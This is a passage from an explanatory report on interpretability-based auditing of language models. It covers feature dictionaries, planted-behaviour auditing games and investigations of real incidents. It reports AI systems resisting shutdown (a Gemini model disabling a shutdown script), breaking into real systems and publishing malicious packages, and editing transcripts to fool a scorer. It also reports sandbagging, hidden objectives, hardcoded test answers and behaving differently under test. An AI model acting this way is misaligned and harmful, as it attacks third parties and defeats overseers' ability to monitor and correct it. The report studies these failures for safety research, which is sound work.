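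Their alternative is to study the learning procedure, which can be written in a few pages of code. This would probably not satisfy an auditor, because the same code could train a sound coding assistant or one that inserts flaws when it writes software for a bank. The difference might lie entirely in the training data.

The argument is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks. They also suggest that future AI systems might understand networks that people cannot. Some parts of a model do have short explanations, such as the small group of neurons that determines verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B.

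### Poor access or poor theory

Many of the failures in neuroscience came from poor access to the nervous system. For example, the worm's wiring diagram left out some signals, and the mouse map contained uncorrected errors. The worms' responses also varied between trials and between animals.

An auditor with a model's weights has none of these problems. Software can record every activation, and no signal travels outside the recorded computation. The auditor can give two copies of the model the same request, change one neuron in one copy, and compare the results. This makes it much easier to test whether a particular part affects a particular answer.

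Other failures would remain even with perfect access, as the microprocessor study shows. Reverse inference is a mistake about what a measurement means, so more precise measurements do not correct it. They also do not help when a probe finds information the model never uses. Correcting these failures requires better theory, or at least better comparisons.

Interpretability researchers have already followed some of Jonas and Kording's advice. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's concept of Texas with its concept of California, they tested a single step of one computation. This was much more like making the chip repeat an addition than watching it start *Donkey Kong*, and the result was much clearer.

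The experiment worked because the researchers knew which step to look for. An auditor who suspects the coding assistant of inserting flaws into code for a bank can design a similar experiment around the bank's name. If nobody has thought of a danger, the auditor has no operation to isolate, and would be in much the same position as Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist, with a complete recording and no theory of what it should contain.

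## Whether such maps exist for today's largest models

Nobody has published anything close to a complete map of one of today's largest models. Researchers have released dictionaries for some models and traced how other models answer a selection of prompts. An auditor would be better placed if the theory and the map already existed.

### Dictionaries published since 2025

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 date from 2024. The main ones since then cover either a small part of a very large model or every layer of a smaller one:

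| Date | Model | Weights | What researchers built | Layers covered | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Not public | A cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features | All | Only the examples Anthropic published |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (dictionary by Goodfire) | 671 billion | Sparse autoencoders | One | Yes |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2, by Google DeepMind) | 270 million to 27 billion | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders in several sizes | All | Yes |

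DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers, is by far the largest open model in the table. But Goodfire's dictionary covers only one of its 61 layers, so it cannot include concepts that R1 forms only at later layers. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, so outsiders can follow a computation from start to finish, but the largest of those models is about one twenty-fifth the size of R1.

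Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as Anthropic's lightweight production model, so it was not the company's most capable one even in early 2025. Anyone can browse the attribution graphs they published, but making a graph for a new prompt requires the model's weights, which nobody outside Anthropic has.

Some of the 2026 work on large open models does not use a dictionary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their J++ lens along with ready-made lenses, and anyone can try one online on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Both make it easier to look inside a large model, but neither is a map, because a lens produces lists of words and readable neurons still have to be labelled and connected.

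### What developers have published about closed models

Auditors will most often have to examine the leading closed models. Anthropic has published several studies of its own models, including the experiments with the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), found representations of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect what the model writes.

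Such studies show that certain features exist and matter, but not how much of the model Anthropic's researchers can explain. Outsiders can't work that out because they have neither the weights nor the full dictionaries. Developers also keep many details of their models' designs secret. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to those designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some of the findings do.

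A company could have a better map than it has published, but Anthropic seems unlikely to have a complete one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes full understanding as a long-term aim and says the company's interpretability team has shifted much of its attention from that aim to other work.

### The labour of checking a billion features

A developer with full access would still have a lot to check. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, covering very rare concepts would take about a billion live features. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 1,900 years of nonstop work, and 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than eight years.

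One minute might be enough to read a few passages and judge whether a label fits them, but not to steer the feature, test it on other languages or look for cases it misses.

Software therefore has to do nearly all the work, and labelling is fairly cheap. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported in 2024, $200 for a million features, a billion labels would cost $200,000. But the map would contain any mistakes the software made, and an error rate of 1 percent would mean 10 million wrong labels.

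People could check a random sample of 10,000 labels in about 167 hours, which would be enough to estimate an error rate of 1 percent to within about 0.2 percentage points. The auditor would then know roughly how many labels were wrong, but not which ones, because the sample would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including any particular feature, such as the one that is active when the coding assistant inserts a flaw for the bank.

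A second AI system could check the first one's labels. If it caught 90 percent of the errors and introduced none of its own, 1 million wrong labels would remain. The two systems might also make the same mistakes, especially if one developer trained both. If the coding assistant labeled its own features, the flaw the auditor was looking for could also affect the labels.

A catalogue is also only the first part of a map. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs. Even if each feature strongly affected just 100 others, the map would have to record 100 billion connections, and somebody would have to test whether they held on unusual inputs.

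### New models and long runs

All this work applies to one version of one model. Further training changes the weights, and since even two dictionaries for the same model can differ so much, a developer could not simply copy the old labels to a new dictionary. Research on new models also takes time. The Jacobian lens study of July 2026 mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by December Lindsey was already comparing Claude Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors.

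Neurons have an advantage here because they need no further training. Shone and Dunlap tested them as detectors on open models. The neurons were generally better at finding harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and found that retraining had reused functions the neurons already had.

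An auditor might therefore be able to keep many neuron labels when a developer updates a model, and focus on the neurons that changed. This would not work for a model trained from scratch, because neuron 2,051 in the new model would be unrelated to neuron 2,051 in the old one.

Long tasks are a different problem, because an attribution graph explains how a model arrived at just one token. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, and it may write a million tokens on one project. If 300 features are active on each token at one layer, the record for that layer contains 300 million feature activations. For 100 agents working together and each writing that much, the record contains 30 billion.

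The steps are also hard to connect. Inside the network, researchers can calculate how a tiny change in one activation would affect a later one. That calculation stops when the model picks a token, because the choice is usually partly random and a tiny change either leaves the token the same or replaces it entirely. If the coding assistant writes a plan in its notes and acts on it an hour later, an auditor has to trace the plan's effect through every token in between.

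When several agents work together, the plan may not be in any one model's activations. One agent could write a function that accepts unsafe input, and another could remove the check that would have caught it. Each change might look like an ordinary edit in that agent's features. The connection between the changes would be in a message or a shared file, which a feature dictionary doesn't cover.

Researchers have begun to adapt their tools to longer texts. In *Circuits Updates – June 2026*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe sparse autoencoders that work with averages over a whole conversation turn. Averaging makes the record much shorter, but it can hide brief events. If a feature reaches a strength of 10 on one token in a 1,000-token turn and is inactive on the rest, its average strength is only 0.01.

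### How small a model has to be

Researchers have also tried to find out how much of a small or unusually simple model they can explain. In November 2025, OpenAI published language models it had trained from scratch with most of their weights held at zero. Each neuron takes input from only a few others, so the circuits for a task should be small enough for a person to follow.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on the project, compares the results with the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 Small for choosing "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. He writes that the earlier circuit has more than two dozen attention components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In the weight-sparse models, about six channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity,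 and a person could often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

The test of these circuits was also somewhat stricter. The GPT-2 study replaced everything outside its circuit with averages over sentences from the task. Those averages still contain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the parts outside the circuit can still supply that information. Gao's group averaged over all the training text, which removes this task-specific information.

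Gao acknowledges that building a more interpretable model is different from explaining an existing one, which makes the comparison with GPT-2 harder to judge. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. The method cannot scale to the most capable models, but Gao hopes that researchers could instead connect a small sparse model to part of an existing one, to explain how the existing model handles a narrow range of inputs. An auditor might use such a method to study how the coding assistant checks passwords, but not to search everything it does.

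Even small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. At the time, the largest one that the center's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had not fully explained another with 432 weights, despite considerable effort.

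AlgZoo sets a very high standard for an explanation, and a model with billions of weights could still have many parts that are easier to follow than these tiny networks. But it shows that scale is not the only difficulty. A network with 432 weights can be inspected in full and labelled without automation, yet the researchers still lacked an explanation of how those weights work together.

### Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems

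Interpretability researchers disagree about what to do next. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. The errors in dictionaries showed no sign of going away, self-repair made experiments hard to interpret, and agents that use tools had made the computations far more complicated. The team had seen progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

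The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024, it judged its sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Zero error would have been very useful but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a slightly lower error would allow people to do. The team learned more from tasks with a clear result, such as testing whether the autoencoders' features detect harmful requests better than an ordinary probe. It now starts most projects with such a task and tries the simplest methods first.

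One of its examples is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Methods for examining the model's internals were expensive to use on a model this large, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They stopped there because changing the wording had answered the question.

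Nanda and colleagues accept that such tasks can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives strategically. They also don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed, and regard it as one bet among several. They favour quicker results partly because they think very powerful AI could arrive within two to five years.

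Nanda had explained the change to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. In his summary, Wiblin calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead", but suggests that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would still help a great deal alongside other safeguards. It matters to an auditor whether the gaps are random, because checking more conversations with the same tools will eventually reveal a concept they miss only occasionally, but not one they never pick up.

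*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew criticism from opposite directions. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. A long-standing sceptic thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable and wanted the field to ask why the ambitious approach had dominated for so long.

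*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to the new way of measuring success. Under it, researchers would judge methods that look inside a model by the same practical results as methods that study its behaviour, even though the former take more resources. Work that leads to understanding without quickly improving a score would then disappear. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it calls a failure by both standards because it can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

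### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the ambitious goal of fully understanding a model, partly by comparing it to debugging a program. Programmers can look for a fault by printing a few values as the program runs and guessing what happened in between. Or they can use a debugger, a tool that shows every step, and often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this understanding would help in the same way when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when it may be pretending to cooperate.

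The other main argument concerns future models. If developers find a safeguard that works but don't know why, they cannot predict when it will stop working. Gao compares this with changing a program's settings at random until a fault disappears. One supporter shares Amodei's worry that developers could spoil a detector by training against it, and expects a deeper understanding to be harder to evade. The same supporter thinks researchers should judge the ambitious projects by where ten years of work might lead, perhaps with AI doing much of the labour.

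Gao disagrees that ambitious research lacks clear measures of progress. One test is to run a model from the explanations of its features. Paulo and Belrose tried this on a single layer, with poor results. Another test, called causal scrubbing, replaces activations inside a circuit with ones from different inputs that should be equivalent according to the explanation. Suppose the explanation is that a component records only whether Mary or John comes first. Researchers could then swap in its activations from any other sentence with the same order, and the model's answer should not change.

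Every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strongest measures that Gao and others could think of. Gao sees this as a reason to continue, because such demanding tests leave the field plenty of room to improve. In the meantime, researchers can use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter. But this requires the field to change what it rewards, since few people want to publish a result that looks no more impressive than an older one, even if it passed a harder test.

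Gao made the remark in December 2025 to encourage researchers. It also gives auditors reason to be cautious about the scores that interpretability papers report, because a circuit that scores 98 percent does so on a test chosen partly because existing methods could pass it.

Another possibility, raised by a mathematician who replied to Gao, is that each small region of the model's possible inputs might have a good explanation, but no single explanation holds for all of them. An auditor could then understand how the coding assistant handles every kind of request anyone has studied. To say anything about other requests, the auditor would also have to show that the regions together cover all possible inputs.

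### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had long been the best-known supporter of full decomposition. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction, without necessarily breaking them down into their smallest parts.

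Lindsey's reasons differ from those of Nanda's group at Google DeepMind, which emphasised how little the ambitious work had achieved. Lindsey emphasises current safety work's need for interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so, and developers want to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

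Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one of the arguments for starting with simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain its behaviour in 2025, but this could fail on a model that decides without writing out its reasoning. The need to look inside models has therefore grown, while two leading teams have put less of their effort into explaining them completely.

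The change makes a complete catalogue from Anthropic less likely in the near future. A team that investigates incidents will probably learn most about the parts of a model involved in behaviour somebody has already noticed. The change may still be compatible with Dario Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, since a monitor can detect many problems without a full map.

In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons act together. AlgZoo's researchers could not fully do this for a network of 432 weights.

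## How audits that looked inside models have fared

Auditors can use dictionaries, steering and readouts of activations long before anyone has a complete map of a model's concepts. The best evidence on how much these tools help comes from audits of models in which researchers planted a problem, because they can check the auditor's answer. Audits of released models matter more in practice, but researchers have no known answer to check them against.

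### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that contain a list, for example, training would encourage lists whether or not they helped the reader.

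*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective planted in a model trained to hide it. So people can uncover such an objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show which tools generally help. A team that has learned the answer also can't repeat the audit on the same model.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game of the same year was less encouraging. Its auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, and black-box access was not enough. A model that hides an ability can give the same answers as a model that lacks it.

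### AuditBench and its 56 models

Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, and the versions differ almost only in that behaviour and in how they were trained to hide it. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write programs that pass tests only because the expected answers are built in.

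The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. In the milder method, they trained the model on good answers to questions that had previously drawn a confession, and in the stricter one they also included the confessions as examples of what to avoid.

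Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted as the auditor. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens while it investigated, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool. It could always chat with the model as well. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Does it use the model's internals? | Successful runs |
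|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside its usual role as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These three tools made no difference when the auditor had to write its own prompts, but they were the best in the study when another model supplied a large and varied set of prompts.

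White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing it. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent with the tools. It hardly changed on models that had learned from demonstrations, and it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

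The sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one such model, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about the subject. However, with two of the black-box tools it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so these results may be better than the tools would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

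Another planted behaviour resembles the coding assistant's treatment of the bank. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling, which makes the model write as a user, revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when used with a helper model. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that clue. An auditor could similarly make the coding assistant write customers' requests and check whether the bank appeared unusually often.

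The dictionary may have missed the favouritism because the researchers recorded activations while the model answered 50 general questions. A feature for Anthropic's staff would probably stay inactive if none of the questions mentioned them, however good the dictionary was.

### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence in a separate test and still not improve an audit. One reason was that the auditor often didn't use its tools. When it had to write its own prompts for the text-completion tool, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. Its prefills often contained words that the model would probably have written anyway.

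Other tools misdirected the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to problems they didn't have, which the auditor then spent its time investigating. The Petri conversations mostly concerned dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and an auditor that had read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. Petri did help with one behaviour, in which the model deferred to users who were wrong. The auditor identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, Petri reduced the successes from 60 to 37. An auditor might therefore do better using both approaches separately than using either alone.

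The auditor, Haiku, did not always guess correctly even when it had relevant evidence. When it audited a model that hardcoded test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this strong clue, Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have understood the clue, so some of the weak results for white-box tools may reflect Haiku's limits.

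The success rates don't account for false alarms. The auditor could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could succeed in 71 percent of runs by naming the same ten every time, without examining any model. Haiku did not have the list, so its results are much better evidence than that person's would be.

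The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. The researchers added each one through short, narrow training, which tends to change a small, readable part of the activations. A tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

Better white-box tools could improve these results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on another benchmark, which required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents given natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, outperformed the baselines. They could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not be able to get.

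### Comparing a model before and after training

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after retraining to look for three kinds of planted problem. Some of their models had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Others misbehaved broadly after training on one narrow bad habit, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated text.

Researchers identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find this behaviour from the model's weights. Such a method could be very useful for auditing the coding assistant, because the auditor would not have to guess that the bank's name was the trigger. But the auditor would need to compare the assistant with a version from before somebody planted the flaw. If the flaw came from the original training, there might be no sound version.

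Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers usually judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap also studied public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In methods whose effects generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. Low scores alone would not have revealed this, but examining the neurons did.

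### Models that recognise tests

Auditors of released models also face the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic has studied this using evidence from inside its models, and reports the work in its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing new models. Its researchers built 100 scenarios to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into misbehaving. The model misbehaved in none of them, and in more than 80 percent it said it suspected a test, as Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

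The researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing simple statements, such as that the following scenario is real or that it is fictional. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though the rate was between 0 and 5 percent in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so general disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the results.

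Sonnet 4.5 had already written in the transcripts that it recognised the tests. Steering added evidence that this recognition affected its behaviour, but didn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. At its worst, the steered model misbehaved in 8 to 9 percent of scenarios, compared with about 11 percent for its predecessor. The 8 to 9 percent figure is the highest result from several artificial settings, so an auditor could not use it to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

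During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of the model's internal state that suggested it believed it was being tested, in cases where it had not said so in the transcripts. These descriptions can be false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The descriptions suggested what to test, and the other experiments gave the auditors better reason to believe the descriptions.

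Unspoken recognition could become more common, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey cites this result from the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It shows what the model can do without writing, but does not establish that the model was concealing anything.

### How Anthropic investigated its own incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts. The instructions for each test described a fictional target and said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

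The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside computers installed it. One leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that this was happening in a simulation.

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that included a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could therefore tell from transcripts that the problem was present, without looking inside the model.

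It was harder to establish why the models had done it. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The investigators now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

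Much of the evidence for this came from showing models the same material under different conditions. The investigators gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1 percent of the time. It could recognise the evidence, but in context it usually explained it away or ignored it.

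The investigators also edited the transcript, adding signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, and let it continue from there. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from doing so. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of runs.

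The same method gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Opus had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The investigators tried three additions to the transcript:

| What the investigators added | Runs in which Opus acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
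| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | About 23%, mostly just reading |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that Opus lacked permission made a large one. This is good evidence about the cause, and the investigators obtained it without examining the model's features or activations. They did need to restart the model at a chosen point in the transcript, which ordinary chat does not allow.

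### What the activations added

Edited transcripts could not show whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, so the investigators looked for signs of such a belief in its activations. Natural language autoencoders described the activations in words, and the template lens, or T-lens, measured how closely an activation resembled the ones that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in connection with 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. The T-lens also detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated, at 11.6 percent of positions compared with 8.2 percent in similar text.

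This could mean that the model had doubts it didn't express, or that its activations contained information from the real websites it had visited, which may not have affected its conclusion. The 19 percent is hard to interpret unless an auditor knows how often the descriptions call things real during a simulated test.

The descriptions also suggested that the model was making excuses. When the investigators interrupted it with questions, it called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers. Of these, 103, or about 4 percent, produced a stable signal of excuse-making. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might simply summarise that argument.

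In another incident, which involved an internal research model, the investigators made a useful comparison between answers in which the model continued and answers in which it stopped. They asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers it said no but continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers produced a stable signal of excuse-making, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped produced none. If the comparison used only this question, it is weak, because the model said no and did not continue in only 15 answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such signal about half the time.

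Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. It relied most on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, which researchers have more experience interpreting. The activations were consistent with those results and slightly strengthened the suspicion that Mythos 5's stated confidence was not genuine. Without the activations, the main findings about biased reasoning and recklessness would still have been supported.

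Written reasoning had serious weaknesses too. One monitor that read it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing harmful was happening. When the investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor the actions alone, it flagged about 50 percent.

Anthropic also tested its cyberattack classifiers. A probe classifier applied to the models' actions flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each of the three main incidents, and a single flag could have ended the session. But many of these turns came before the models had reached the internet, when they were only doing the hacking exercise. The classifiers detected hacking, but an investigator could not have learned from them that a model had mistaken a real company for a fictional one.

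Neither internal nor behavioural evidence identified a definite cause in training. The pre-release audits had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. None included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. White-box tools used in those audits would have had the same gap, because activations from other tests could not show how a model would respond to this one.

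When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. In every run where it did, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Recognising a test seems to have improved Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but Mythos 5 acted harmfully while believing it was in a simulation. An auditor who finds a feature for "this is a test" therefore cannot assume that it always makes the model look safer.

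### An investigation that relied on transcripts

Investigators of another incident had no evidence from inside the models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but could not run the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer could either.

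The agents looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones that it had missed. A separate record of activations might have helped, because the agents would have had to alter that too. Henry argues that reading a model's internals depends less on the model's cooperation than reading what it writes does, but accepts that someone with access to a probe can learn to evade it.

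The break-in could have been detected without reading activations. OpenAI said that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combined the company's evidence into an overall judgement, claiming that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its argument does not depend on a complete catalogue of features. It includes claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

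To support the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each gives only moderate reason for confidence. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but less so if they share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges one possible shared weakness, that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

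For problems that appear only in certain contexts, such as the coding assistant's flaw, the report instead says that the expected harm is low, and accepts that some may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. An auditor could agree and still be unable to tell the bank that its software is safe.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

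METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods behind the report would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's agreement therefore gives little assurance about a more capable model, even one that passes the same tests.

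## What a map would have to show for each kind of audit finding

An audit method can be useful even if nobody knows how often it fails. If a feature leads an auditor to a flaw in the coding assistant's programs, other people can check the flaw for themselves. The failure rate becomes critical when the auditor finds nothing and wants to report that nothing is wrong. A map of a model's concepts therefore has to meet a different standard for each finding:

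| Finding | What the map must provide | How to test it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem is present | A few accurate features that lead to it | Confirm the problem without using the map | Possible now, though tests of behaviour often find the same problems |
| A problem had a certain cause | A faithful account of one episode | Change the proposed cause, and its rivals, and see whether the outcome changes as predicted | Possible for some short computations, but not for long tasks |
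| A problem is absent | A known, low miss rate over all the ways the problem could occur | Plant many realistic problems and count the misses | Nobody has shown a low enough miss rate |

### Showing that a problem is present

A map that covers 1 percent of the assistant's features can be enough to find a problem, as long as it includes the right feature. Mistakes elsewhere in the map waste the auditor's time but do little other harm, provided the auditor checks each lead.

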